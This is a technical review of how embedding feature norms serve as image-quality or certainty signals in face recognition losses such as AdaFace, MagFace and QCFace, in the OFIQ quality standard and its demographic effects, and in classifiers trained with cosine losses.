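The average and standard deviation are running figures over recent batches. A norm has to lie about three standard deviations from the average to reach either end of the scale. The loss then replaces the cosine for the correct person with

cos(angle + angular margin) − additive margin

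where the angular margin is −0.4 × q, in radians, and the additive margin is 0.4 × q + 0.4. At q = −1 the formula is ArcFace, and at q = 0 it is CosFace. At q = 1 the angular margin is negative and the additive margin is 0.8.

Suppose the average norm is 22 and the standard deviation is 2. Here is what happens to a clear face with a norm of 26 and a blurred face with a norm of 18:

| | Clear face, norm 26 | Blurred face, norm 18 |
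|---|---|---|
| q | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| Angular margin | −15.1 degrees | +15.1 degrees |
| Additive margin | 0.664 | 0.136 |
| Adjusted cosine at 45 degrees (plain cosine 0.71) | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Gradient multiplier at 45 degrees | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| Gradient multiplier at 75 degrees | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| Gradient multiplier at 100 degrees | 1.01 | 0.92 |

Each angle in the table is between the face's embedding and the weight vector of the correct person, so a larger angle means a harder face. The gradient multiplier is the derivative of the adjusted cosine with respect to the original cosine, and equals cos(angular margin) + sin(angular margin) / tan(angle). The training signal that pulls a face towards its own identity is 64 × multiplier × (1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct person.

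As Kim and colleagues intended, the multiplier rises with difficulty for the clear face and falls for the blurred face. But the blurred face still has the larger multiplier at 45 and 75 degrees, and the clear face overtakes it only beyond 90 degrees. The formula mostly shifts training emphasis from blurred faces that are too hard to recognize to easier blurred ones, and less from blurred faces to clear ones. The clear face also has to meet a stricter standard, shown by its lower adjusted cosine, so its training signal fades later.

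The slope of the adjusted cosine with respect to q is 0.4 × (sin(angle − 0.4 × q) − 1), which is never positive. Shortening an embedding therefore never lowers the adjusted cosine and almost always raises it, so the network could reduce its loss by shrinking its embeddings. Kim and colleagues prevent this by stopping the gradient through q, so that training treats q as a fixed number. MagFace, an earlier loss, deliberately lets the gradient through to shape the norm.

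### What the norm added in AdaFace's tests

To test their choice of the norm as the signal, Kim and colleagues trained a small network on a sixth of their data and replaced the norm with other quantities. They compared these versions with CurricularFace, an older loss that changes its emphasis during training and ignores image quality. They report average accuracy on five benchmarks of clear photos and an average identification score on IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos.

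| Signal that sets the margin | Clear photos | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 93.74 | 35.40 |
| Probability of the correct person | 93.46 | 35.17 |
| 1 − BRISQUE | 93.43 | 34.55 |
| None (CurricularFace) | 93.43 | 32.92 |

All three signals beat CurricularFace on surveillance footage, and the norm did best. Its lead over class probability is only 0.23 points, about as much as the score varied with the size of the margin. The BRISQUE version was at a disadvantage because the researchers computed its scores before adding crops and blur. The table is decent evidence that adapting the margin helps, but weak evidence that the norm is the best signal for adapting it.

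The benefit also depends on having bad training images to ignore. With a larger network and no added damage, AdaFace scored 40.95 on surveillance footage and CurricularFace scored 41.00. When the researchers randomly damaged training images, AdaFace rose to 41.82 and CurricularFace fell to 40.84.

In 2022, AdaFace outperformed its rivals on poor-quality images. When the methods were trained on the same 5.8 million images, it ranked the right person first in 68.2% of searches on TinyFace, a benchmark of very small faces, against 63.9% for the next best method. When the search image came from surveillance video and the reference was a good photo, it scored 65.3%, against 57.4% for ArcFace. The two performed almost equally on clear photos. Better training data provided much of the improvement that the adaptive margin was meant to provide. With a newer training set, WebFace4M, AdaFace's lead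 shrank, and it scored 72.0% on TinyFace against 71.1% for ArcFace.

Kim and colleagues mention the risk that their method, AdaFace, gives extra weight to a clear photo with the wrong name attached, because the photo looks like a hard, high-quality example.

### Image quality and biometric utility

Kim and colleagues define image quality as how faithfully a picture captures the original scene, which is roughly what BRISQUE measures. In *FunFace*, Babnik, Boutros and colleagues (2026) tested how much image quality can differ from biometric utility, which is how useful a photo is for recognition.

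An error-versus-discard test used an AdaFace network on XQLFW, a face benchmark with wide differences in quality. It compared discarding the images rated worst by BRISQUE with discarding those rated worst by CR-FIQA, which estimates utility from how close a face lies to its own identity compared with the nearest other one. Discarding more images by CR-FIQA lowered the rate of wrongly rejected pairs, while discarding more by BRISQUE raised it. On this benchmark, BRISQUE, which AdaFace's designers had used as their measure of quality, did worse than random discarding would be expected to do. A correlation between the norm and BRISQUE is therefore weak evidence that the norm picks out useful photos.

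Babnik and colleagues then compared the norm with utility directly, using CR-FIQA and two other utility estimators. In all three comparisons, the norm rose with utility among low-utility photos, then fell as utility increased further. The most useful photos therefore tended to have somewhat smaller norms than the middling ones. Photos with a large norm varied widely in utility.

How useful the norm is depends on the task. A passport gate that asks for a new photo when the embedding's norm is very low would catch many bad captures. But a system that keeps the embedding with the highest norm from ten good photos could end up with one of the less useful ones.

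Babnik and colleagues don't explain the downward part of the curve. It might be a property of the utility estimators, which are trained programs and could share a flaw. An error-versus-discard curve for the norm would test this directly, but they plotted such curves only for BRISQUE and CR-FIQA.

Dilaver and Riggan (2026) report a similar result in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*. They compared the norm with SER-FIQ, which rates a face by how stable its embedding stays when parts of the network drop out at random. Over 1,000 images the correlation was only 0.10. A probability computed from the angles to the correct person and the nearest wrong ones had a correlation of about 0.5 with SER-FIQ. The two papers' results may reflect the same relation, because one that rises and then falls can produce a correlation near zero. The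 papers differ on poor images, however. Dilaver and Riggan report that degraded photos fall within a narrow range of norms, which makes them hard to rank against one another.

The norm doesn't match image quality in the everyday sense either. Yu and Wei (2024), in *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition*, varied one property of a face photo at a time and recorded the norm of the vector for the whole face:

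- **Head turn.** The norm fell almost in a straight line as the head turned from frontal to profile. For turns of up to 45 degrees, the correlation was −0.44.
- **Motion blur.** Smearing sharp photos by 6, 12 and 18 pixels lowered the norm, with a correlation of −0.58.
- **Expression.** Ranking four expressions by how many facial movements they involve gave a correlation of 0.03.

When the head turns, the norm behaves more like utility than like sharpness. Yu and Wei's network has a second vector that summarises separate regions of the face. Its norm, by contrast, hardly changed for head turns of up to 45 degrees (0.03), but it fell with stronger expressions (−0.43). So even within one system, a defect can change the norm of one vector and leave the norm of another almost unchanged.

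A third meaning is recognizability, or whether a photo contains a usable identity at all. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) measures it by averaging the embeddings of faces that nobody could identify and computing how far a new embedding lies from that average. Photos close to the average are hard for people to identify too. If unrecognizable photos of different people all have embeddings in the same region, they will look similar to the network, which would explain the false matches between poor photos that Ranjan and colleagues had to correct for. This measure relies on an embedding's direction, so it can flag a bad photo without using the norm.

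### FunFace: adding utility to the margin

Babnik and colleagues kept AdaFace's formulas and changed the number that goes into them. In place of q, they use

λ × q + (1 − λ) × r

where r is a score based on the certainty ratio. This ratio divides the face's cosine with its own identity by its cosine with the nearest wrong identity. A face with cosines of 0.6 and 0.2 has a ratio of about 3, and one with cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 has a ratio of about 1.2. Running averages bring the ratio to the same scale from −1 to 1 as the norm. At λ = 1 the method is AdaFace.

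FunFace and AdaFace scored about the same on clear photos, but FunFace scored higher on poor ones with every training set. Trained on WebFace4M, it ranked the right person first in 73.3% of TinyFace searches, compared with AdaFace's published 72.0%. On SurvFace, a surveillance benchmark, it accepted 16.2% of same-person pairs at a false accept rate of 1%, compared with 10.4% for AdaFace.

Much of this gain seems to come from new kinds of random damage that Babnik and colleagues added to the training images, including noise, rotation and masks over part of the face. When they retrained AdaFace with the same damage, its TinyFace score rose from 72.0% to 73.0%, which leaves about 0.3 points for the new loss. Without any random damage, the two losses scored 71.0% and 71.1%. The SurvFace comparison used AdaFace's released models, which were trained without the extra damage, so it can't separate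 the effect of the loss from the effect of the damage.

The best TinyFace result came at a mixing weight of λ = 0.1, where the norm supplies only a tenth of the signal. Scores fell steadily to 72.3% at λ = 0.9, then rose to 73.0% at λ = 1, which uses the norm alone. This 0.7-point jump between neighbouring settings also suggests that a difference of 0.3 points could be noise. FunFace's loss took about 16 times as long to compute as AdaFace's because it has to find the nearest wrong identity for every face.

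## Can a network be trained to store image quality in the norm?

Researchers can train a face network so that an embedding's norm is larger for faces the network recognizes more easily. The best-known method is MagFace, and the reference software for the international standard on face image quality takes its overall score from a MagFace network. The norm in such a network measures biometric utility more than sharpness, because training ties it to how closely a photo resembles other photos of the same person. Test results differ on how much rejecting low-scoring photos helps.

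### What MagFace adds to ArcFace

In face recognition, a person's class weight vector is often called the class centre. With ArcFace, the loss for one face is

loss = −ln( e^(s × cos(θ + m)) / (e^(s × cos(θ + m)) + B) )

where θ is the angle to the correct centre, m is the margin (usually 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees), s is a constant, usually 64, and B is the sum of e^(s × cos θ_j) over all the other centres. A face 30 degrees from its centre has to beat the other identities as if it were 58.6 degrees away.

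Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *MagFace* that ArcFace's fixed margin doesn't sort a person's photos by quality, so a sharp portrait can end up at the edge of the person's region and a blurred frame near the centre. They also plotted norm against closeness to the centre for 512 training faces. With ArcFace, the easy faces, those close to their centre, had widely varying norms, including the smallest in the sample. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that ArcFace norms rise with picture quality, but Kim and colleagues compared norms with BRISQUE image-quality scores rather than angles to the centre, and both samples were small.

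MagFace makes the margin grow with the feature norm, written a below, and adds a term that rewards long vectors:

loss = ArcFace loss with margin m(a) + λ × g(a)

m(a) = l + (u − l) × (a − 10) / 100

g(a) = 1/a + a / 110²

The norm is assumed to lie between 10 and 110, and l and u are the margins at those bounds. In the supplement, Meng and colleagues report the best recognition results with l = 0.40, u = 0.80 and λ = 35. g falls as the norm grows, and its slope reaches zero at 110.

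Lengthening a vector increases its margin, which raises the loss, but it also lowers the loss through g. For a face near its centre, the larger margin adds almost nothing to the loss, so lengthening the vector lowers the total. For a face far from its centre, the larger margin adds more to the loss than g takes away, so shortening the vector lowers the total.

### Why each face has one best norm

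Meng and colleagues prove that, with all the angles fixed, each face has a single norm that minimises the loss. This norm is larger for a face that is closer to its own centre or further from the other centres.

The proof compares two rates. As the norm increases, the growing margin raises the loss at a rate of

s × K × (1 − p) × sin(θ + m(a))

where K is the slope of the margin, here 0.004 radians per unit of norm, and p is the probability of the correct person after the margin. The reward lowers the loss at a rate of

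λ × (1/a² − 1/110²)

The best norm is the one at which the two rates are equal. As long as θ + m(a) is at most 90 degrees, the first rate increases with the norm, because a larger margin raises both the sine and 1 − p. The second rate decreases and reaches zero at 110. A rising curve and a falling curve can cross only once. To guarantee that they do cross, λ must be large enough for the reward to win at a norm of 10, which requires

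λ ≥ s × K / (1/10² − 1/110²)

This comes to 25.8 with the settings above, so 35 is enough.

The same reasoning explains the ordering. Moving a face away from its centre raises the first rate at every norm, so the crossing point shifts to a smaller norm. Bringing other centres closer increases B, which raises 1 − p and also shifts the crossing point to a smaller norm.

Suppose there are 85,000 other identities, about as many as in Meng and colleagues' training set, and all their centres are at right angles to the face. B is then 85,000.

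| | Easy face, 30° from its centre | Middling face, 50° | Hard face, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward push at norm 35 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Downward push at norm 35 | almost 0 | 0.056 | 0.256 |
| Best norm | 102 | 32 | 12 |
| Margin at the best norm | 44° | 28° | 23° |

At a norm of 35, there is no downward push on the easy face's norm, while the downward push on the hard face's norm is ten times the upward push. The best norm changes very quickly at angles between 30 and 60 degrees, so in principle the norm separates faces of medium difficulty well.

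Real networks don't get close to these values. In the supplement's test with the same settings, the margins in the training set averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.46 to 0.53, which corresponds to norms of about 25 to 43. This is probably because the reward is weak. It pushes the norm upward at a rate of 0.24 at norm 12 but only 0.026 at norm 35, and weight decay and the shared weights work against it. The proof is therefore a better guide to the order of the norms than to their size.

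Even the order depends on some assumptions:

- **The vectors move freely.** The proof adjusts one face's norm while every angle stays fixed, but a real update changes all the embeddings at once.
- **The angle plus the margin stays within 90 degrees.** Meng and colleagues argue that this is almost certain for correctly classified faces when there are many identities. Their argument treats the angles as uniformly spread between 0 and 180 degrees, whereas random directions in 512 dimensions lie close to 90 degrees apart. With the settings above, the proof covers faces up to about 67 degrees from their centre. Beyond that, the order reverses slightly, and a face at 90 degrees has a best norm of 12.1 compared with 11.6 at 67 degrees.
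- **Bad photos lie far from the centre.** The loss contains no quality label. A sharp photo with the wrong name attached is far from its assigned centre, so it gets a short vector too.

The first two are technical and probably do little harm, but the third makes the norm an estimate of how typical a photo is of the network's representation of the person.

### How well the norm works in tests

Meng and colleagues sampled 100,000 faces from IJB-C, a benchmark of photos and video frames taken in uncontrolled conditions, and sorted them into eight groups by norm, from below 24 to above 36. They averaged the pictures in each group, and the average face became more detailed as the norm rose. This is partly an effect of pose, since frontal faces line up better when averaged, so a more detailed average doesn't mean that each photo was sharper. Individual examples followed a similar trend, though.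 At a norm of about 15 there was no visible face or a very noisy one, at 28 most faces were in profile, and at 35 most were frontal and clear.

The stronger evidence comes from error-versus-discard curves on three benchmarks. Meng and colleagues compared the norm with three general picture-quality programs (BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE), two face-quality methods (FaceQNet and SER-FIQ) and DUL, which trains a network to estimate the uncertainty of its embeddings. They set the match threshold so that it wrongly accepted one in a thousand different-person pairs. The norm gave the lowest curve throughout, whether the matching embeddings came from MagFace or ArcFace. The picture-quality programs mostly did worst, which fits Babnik and colleagues' finding that discarding photos by BRISQUE raised the error rate.

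Recognition also improved. The table shows true accept rates on IJB-C, in percent:

| Method | False accept rate of one in a million | One in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 85.65 | 95.74 |
| CosFace | 87.96 | 95.56 |
| MagFace | 89.26 | 95.81 |
| MagFace, pooled by norm | 90.24 | 95.97 |

The last row shows the results of combining several photos of a person by adding their raw embeddings, whereas the standard method first scales each one to length 1. With two photos of norms 36 and 24, the first gets a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Adding raw embeddings gained about one point at the strictest threshold and 0.16 points at the loosest. Meng and colleagues didn't report the same pooling for ArcFace embeddings, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depended on MagFace's training.

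MagFace's advantage over ArcFace depends on the margins. With a smaller network, ArcFace reached 83.88% on IJB-C at the strictest threshold. Four versions of MagFace with different margin ranges reached 81.12%, 85.82%, 84.35% and 81.64%, so two did worse than ArcFace. The two widest ranges also break the condition in the proof, since they would need a λ of about 42 and 87 rather than 35. With λ at 35, the best norm for the hardest faces would be below the lower bound of 10.

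### Putting the norm into the match score

MagFace still matches faces by cosine, so its match score does not depend on the norm. *QMagFace* (Terhorst, 2023) instead uses a comparison function that accounts for the quality of both photos, as indicated by their feature norms. This matters because a cosine of 0.3 between two sharp portraits is good evidence that they show different people, while the same cosine between two blurred frames could easily come from one person.

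An independent comparison gave mixed results. *QCFace* (Doan-Ngo, Diep and colleagues, 2025) trained many face recognition methods under the same conditions. QMagFace was more accurate than plain MagFace on all six of the paper's high-quality benchmarks, including CPLFW, which pairs photos taken in different poses, where it scored 90.7% against 89.6%. It did worse at every reported threshold on IJB-B and IJB-C. At a false accept rate of one in ten thousand, its true accept rate on IJB-C was 91.2%, against 93.4% for MagFace. Part of this drop may occur because the norm of an IJB template also depends on how well its images agree.

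### QCFace: separating the norm from the direction

Doan-Ngo and colleagues argue that MagFace entangles the direction and length of the feature vector because its margin depends on the norm. The norm affects the gradient that turns the vector, and the angle affects the gradient that changes its length. They warn that a face far from its centre could get a long vector because the reward for length overwhelms the weak shortening gradient, and that the vector of a face near its centre could keep shrinking if it starts short.

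The coupling exists, but neither failure follows from MagFace's loss with the settings in the worked example. In that example, the loss strongly pushes the hard face's norm down from 35 and pushes an easy face's norm up from 12. The failures would have to come from angles that shift during training or from different settings. The weak reward at larger norms is a simpler explanation for why MagFace's norms stay in a narrow range.

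QCFace uses two separate terms. The first is ordinary ArcFace with a constant margin, which trains only the direction. The second trains only the norm:

k × p × (1/a + a/u²) + (1 − p) × (1/a + a/l²) − b

Here p is the probability of the correct person, computed without a margin and treated as a fixed number, and l and u are the smallest and largest norms. The constant k makes the target norm roughly proportional to p, and b shifts the minimum to zero. Doan-Ngo and colleagues call this a "hard margin" because each face has a definite target norm, although the margin never changes.

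Solving for the minimum gives the target:

target norm = √( (k × p + 1 − p) / (k × p/u² + (1 − p)/l²) )

The plotted norms ran from 1 to 100, matching the chosen bounds. The target is 100 at p = 1 and 1 at p = 0. With k = 1, a face with p = 0.5 would have a target of only 1.4. Raising that target to about 50, halfway between the bounds, requires a k of about 3,400.

However, p is close to 1 for almost any face the network handles reasonably well. With 85,000 other identities at right angles, as before, a face 70 degrees from its centre already has a p above 0.999 and a target of about 100. At 80 degrees p is 0.44 and the target is about 46, and at 85 degrees the target is about 3. The norm could therefore be good at flagging unrecognizable or mislabeled photos but poor at ranking ordinary ones. Doan-Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that most training data end up with large norms, and that unrecognizable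 and mislabeled faces both have small norms.

QCFace had the best recognition results in their comparison:

| Method | IJB-C, false accept rate of one in a million | IJB-B, same rate | TinyFace, right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 82.85 | 36.71 | 57.7 |
| MagFace | 81.64 | 38.10 | 57.8 |
| AdaFace | 80.43 | 35.01 | 60.8 |
| QCFace | 88.85 | 34.42 | 62.6 |
| QCFace with QMagFace's score | 80.57 | 37.89 | 64.9 |

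All figures are percentages. QCFace lost to its rivals on IJB-B at the strictest threshold, which Doan-Ngo and colleagues attribute to very poor images.

The retrained competing models performed much worse than their published versions. MagFace's published 89.26% on IJB-C is slightly higher than QCFace's 88.85%, and AdaFace's published TinyFace results were around 70%. Doan-Ngo and colleagues started training with a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of Meng and colleagues' rate, and the training data may also differ. The table is good evidence that QCFace works better than MagFace under this training recipe, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned MagFace.

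The evidence that QCFace's norm works as a quality score is mainly example photos and the spread of norms in each benchmark. An error-versus-discard comparison with MagFace would test this more directly.

Belabbaci (2026), in *Learning to Attract and Repel*, raises a different objection, that blur, occlusion and poor light can distort quality estimates that use only the norm. He proposes a loss that combines the norm with an attention-based signal. In a recognition system, though, a quality score is partly meant to reflect blur, so the objection matters when the norm falls for a blurred face that the system could still identify.

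### Other ways to estimate face quality

Several methods leave the recognition network unchanged and test how it reacts to a photo. SER-FIQ, the dropout method that Dilaver and Riggan used, is slow because it needs many runs of the network. Meng and colleagues used 100 runs per photo, which gives 4,950 pairs of results to compare, while a MagFace norm needs one run. *ViT-FIQA* (2025) lists other approaches of this kind. GraFIQ uses the size of the network's gradients, and FaceQAN measures how much an attacker must alter a photo before recognition fails. DifFIQA tests the embedding with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which makes it accurate but slow.

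CR-FIQA, which Babnik and colleagues used to measure utility, learns from nearly the same information as MagFace's loss but puts the quality score in a separate output, so the score doesn't interfere with the embedding.

A quality score can easily predict the mistakes of the network it came from, but a public tool needs to predict other networks' mistakes, which is harder. *ViTNT-FIQA* (Ozgur, 2026) therefore compares a new method with 15 others on four recognition networks, trained with ArcFace, ElasticFace, MagFace and CurricularFace. The new method measures distances between successive sets of patch vectors inside a vision transformer. It needs no training for quality, and Ozgur reports that it is competitive.

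NIST runs a tougher version of this test with photos from real border crossings.

### From a norm to a passport-photo score

ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for measuring face image quality, in April 2025. It defines a unified quality score for the whole photo and 27 component measures of particular properties. The unified score should predict recognition performance, while a traveller can use the components to see what to fix. The reference implementation is Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), free software from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), described on its page *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)*.

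OFIQ takes its unified score from a MagFace network. Tams (2023), one of the developers, compared several network sizes and found that a 100-layer network was accurate but slow, while a 50-layer one was fast with good accuracy. The released software uses a 50-layer network, according to *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026), which also shows four example photos with scores of 84, 61, 26 and 7.

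The published score is a whole number from 0 to 100, whereas a norm has no natural maximum. Turning one into the other requires a function that always increases and levels off at both ends, such as the S-shaped curve

score = 100 / (1 + e^((c − norm) / w))

where c is the norm that gets a score of 50 and w sets how gradually the curve rises. With c = 23 and w = 2.6, for example, norms of 15, 20, 23, 28 and 35 would become scores of 4, 24, 50, 87 and 99. Any such function keeps the photos in the same order, apart from ties caused by rounding, so it barely affects an error-versus-discard curve. It does decide where a threshold falls. A score of 84 doesn't mean that a match has an 84% chance of succeeding.

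The standard sets no thresholds. A separate technical report will recommend values for each use, according to *OFIQ Frequently Asked Questions* from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's shared border and police databases.

### What happened in NIST's test and at the border

NIST tested OFIQ's score on pairs of photos of the same person, one from a visa-type application and one from a webcam at airport arrivals. *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability* (Busch, Doersch and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which started from an error rate of 5% and discarded the arrival photos with the lowest scores. The error rates came from the consensus of 15 recognition algorithms, which did not have to include MagFace. The error fell faster with OFIQ's score than with the alternatives, which is why the standards group chose MagFace. This is better evidence than Meng and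 colleagues' own curves because it tests whether the score predicts other systems' failures on operational photos.

OFIQ may have since lost its lead in the NIST test. In September 2025, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported that the companies Daon and Pixel topped NIST's rankings, and that the research institute Fraunhofer IGD came first when the worst 1% of photos were removed. However, Busch's July 2026 slides still describe OFIQ as the best performer in the test.

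Researchers at the US Department of Homeland Security were much less favourable about OFIQ. They tested it with 16 commercial recognition systems and found "extremely limited utility" for the department's purposes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ had scored as very poor, and filtering by score did not substantially reduce errors. Taking another photo sometimes did not significantly improve quality. The researchers thought OFIQ could still help choose the best of several photos.

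According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*, Busch objected that the size of the dataset and the choice of systems made the study less relevant to OFIQ's intended users. The two results can also both be right. NIST's test starts with 5% of pairs failing, so there are many failures to predict. If a system instead failed on 0.5% of pairs, 5 out of 1,000 travellers would fail to match. Rejecting the 50 lowest-scoring photos would then inconvenience at least 45 people whose photos would have worked, even if the score predicted failures perfectly. A quality filter becomes less useful as recognition systems improve, though the score could still be useful for photos that will be kept in a database or a passport for ten years.

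OFIQ is intended mainly for the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records a face image and fingerprints for travellers from outside the EU. The system started operating on 12 October 2025 and involves 29 countries. As of January 2026, eu-LISA had not yet integrated OFIQ into the systems it manages, but planned to make it available to them. A second version of OFIQ is due in 2027.

### Differences between groups of people

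A threshold on the score affects people unequally if some groups tend to get lower scores. The unified score and the component measures need to be considered separately here, because only the unified score comes from a norm.

The clearest problems are in the components that measure brightness. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) ran OFIQ on photos of people whose skin tone they had labelled by hand or knew from the dataset. Photos of people with darker skin scored lower on average brightness and on dynamic range, the spread between dark and light. In *Demographic Differentials in Face Image Quality*, Dörsch, Merkle and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real and synthetic faces, and discard rates were higher for people with darker skin. eu-LISA acknowledges the problem with the exposure measures and says that OFIQ 2 will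 include new algorithms.

Kabbani and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in the unified score between skin tones, and no clear difference by age or gender. NIST's results, reported by Busch and colleagues, show slightly lower unified scores for West African men and women and for East African women. NIST used well-lit, frontal application photos, so bad lighting is an unlikely cause.

By far the largest test, *OFIQ Evaluation* (Gentric, 2024), found that women's images were rejected more often than men's. It scored 8 million images of 4 million people, with gender and nationality taken from their passports. A threshold that rejected 1% of men rejected 2.7% of women, and one that rejected 0.1% of men rejected 0.31% of women. The gap appeared in every country and in both passport photos and live captures. The sample included too few people with African passports to draw conclusions about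 darker skin. Gentric works for IDEMIA, which submits its own quality algorithms to NIST and so has a commercial interest in the result.

These findings can be reconciled. If men's and women's scores both followed bell curves with the same spread, a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations between them would produce Gentric's figures. The curves would mostly overlap, and a difference of that size is easy to miss in a small sample. But thresholds cut into the low end of the distribution, where a modest shift has a large relative effect on the share of scores below the threshold. Plots of whole distributions, like Kabbani and colleagues', are therefore a poor way to rule out such a shift.

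A lower norm for women could also accurately predict more failed matches. Busch notes that studies have generally found lower recognition accuracy for women and children. If a network recognizes women less well, it will place their photos further from their centres, and MagFace will give them shorter vectors. The score would then be accurate, but travellers would be asked for new photos because of the network's weakness. To separate this from a bias in the score itself, researchers would need to compare false non-match rates for women and men with equal scores, preferably using recognition systems trained on different data.

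## Does the norm mean anything when the loss ignores it?

In many networks trained with a loss that depends only on cosines, clearer and more familiar pictures tend to have longer embeddings, and the network also handles these pictures more accurately. The evidence comes from image classifiers, networks trained without labels, and models that match pictures to captions. But the effect is often modest, and a norm that predicts errors well on one dataset can fail on another.

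Most of these networks learn by contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of two altered copies of a picture together and pushes those of different pictures apart. InfoNCE, the loss that SimCLR uses, applies a softmax over cosines, treating the other copy as the correct class and unrelated pictures as wrong classes. SimSiam doesn't push embeddings apart, and avoids giving all pictures the same embedding by sending the gradient to only one copy of each pair. CLIP applies contrastive training to photos and their captions. None of these losses depends on the norm, so any meaning the norm has is a by-product of training.

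### The norm as a concentration

The von Mises–Fisher distribution is roughly a bell curve for directions. It spreads probability over a sphere of radius 1 around a mean direction μ, and a number κ, the concentration, sets how tightly. In n dimensions, the density at a unit vector x is

density(x) = C(κ) × exp(κ × cosine of the angle between x and μ)

C(κ) = κ^(n/2 − 1) / ((2π)^(n/2) × I(κ))

where I is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, of order n/2 − 1. The factor C(κ) makes the total probability 1. When κ is 0, every direction is equally likely.

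An embedding can supply both parameters, with its direction as μ and its norm as κ, so the network needs no extra output. The exponent is then the dot product of the embedding with x. The longer the vector, the smaller the patch of the sphere in which the network can place the picture.

This is hard to take literally, because the same κ gives a very different spread around μ in different dimensions. The table shows the average cosine between μ and a random draw from the distribution.

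| Norm used as κ | 3 dimensions | 128 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

If the norm were the concentration, the MagFace training norms of about 25 to 43 described earlier would give average cosines between 0.05 and 0.08 in 512 dimensions. Cosines that low would mean the network could barely identify faces, yet it recognises people reliably. At best, then, an ordinary network's feature norm ranks pictures by certainty without giving the actual concentration.

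### Right and wrong answers in classifiers

Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, tested whether the norm separates a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. They trained networks with five losses on four small-image datasets and computed the norm's AUROC for this task. In the standard loss, softmax on dot products, the norm affects the probabilities. The cosine loss and ArcFace depend only on angles. Their own vMF loss uses the norm as the concentration parameter κ, and the fifth loss places embeddings in hyperbolic space.

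| Dataset | Standard softmax | Cosine | ArcFace | vMF | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The norm was a better signal under the cosine loss than under standard softmax on three datasets, and the two tied on the fourth. This is surprising, since only standard softmax uses the norm in its predictions. One possible reason is that standard softmax separates classes largely by lengthening vectors, as Scott and colleagues note, so its norms may depend more on what lowers the training loss than on how hard a picture is. The table compares norms only with one another, so it doesn't show whether any of them is a better signal than the network's own top probability.

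One proposed explanation for why ambiguous images get small norms under a cosine loss is that such an image could plausibly have several labels, each of which pulls its embedding in a different direction. If the pulls roughly cancel, the embedding ends up near the origin. This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of a cosine loss is perpendicular to the embedding and cannot pull a freely moving vector inwards. The cancellation would have to happen through the network's shared weights, for example if the network adds up evidence for several classes and the contributions point in different directions.

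Building the norm into the loss helped less than one might expect. The vMF loss replaces each embedding with a distribution, draws ten samples from it and averages the loss over them. Networks with this loss trained poorly at first because typical initial norms were far too small for high dimensions, as the first table suggests. Scott and colleagues therefore chose starting norms that give an average cosine of 0.4, which requires a norm of about 1.4 in 3 dimensions and 244 in 512. Even so, the resulting norm had the lowest AUROC of the five on CIFAR-10.

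The vMF loss improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, its calibration error was 7.9%, compared with 20.6% for standard softmax and 21.8% for the cosine loss. But when Scott and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out data, the error for standard softmax dropped to 2.2%, while the error for vMF barely changed, at 8.0%. Using the norm this way therefore mainly makes sense when there is no labelled data to spare for fitting a temperature.

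### Using the norm to compare pictures

*A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (Kirchhof, Roth and colleagues, 2022) applied the same interpretation of the norm to image retrieval, where a system has to find other pictures of the same bird species or car model. Its loss compares a picture's distribution with a distribution for each class. The norm works like a separate temperature for each picture, as it does in ordinary softmax.

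Accounting for each image's feature norm in training raised the share of searches whose top result was correct by 0.6 percentage points on birds and 0.3 on cars. These gains are small, since scores in the main comparison varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between training runs. Letting each class spread further in some directions than in others gave a larger gain of about 2 points.

Replacing cosine similarity at search time with Euclidean distance, which depends on the norm, lowered retrieval scores by up to 5.3 points. Similarly, Scott and colleagues found that switching to cosine similarity at search time improved retrieval for networks trained with standard softmax. These results make sense if the norm reflects how clearly an object is visible to the network, because a sharp and a blurred photo of the same car should match even though their norms differ.

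Kirchhof and colleagues also looked at the training pictures of cars with the shortest and longest embeddings. In many of the pictures with short embeddings, random cropping had removed characteristic parts of the car, or there were several prominent objects. The pictures with long embeddings had lighting and camera angles that showed the distinctive parts. The difference also appeared among pictures of the same car model. However, their loss used the norm, so we can't tell from these pictures whether a purely cosine loss would produce the same pattern.

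### Networks that train without labels

Draganov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the norm can be meaningful even when the loss ignores it. They trained SimCLR and SimSiam networks on unlabelled images and measured the norm at the layer where the loss applies. Engineers usually discard SimCLR's last few layers after training and use the output of an earlier one, so the results may not hold for the vectors people use in practice.

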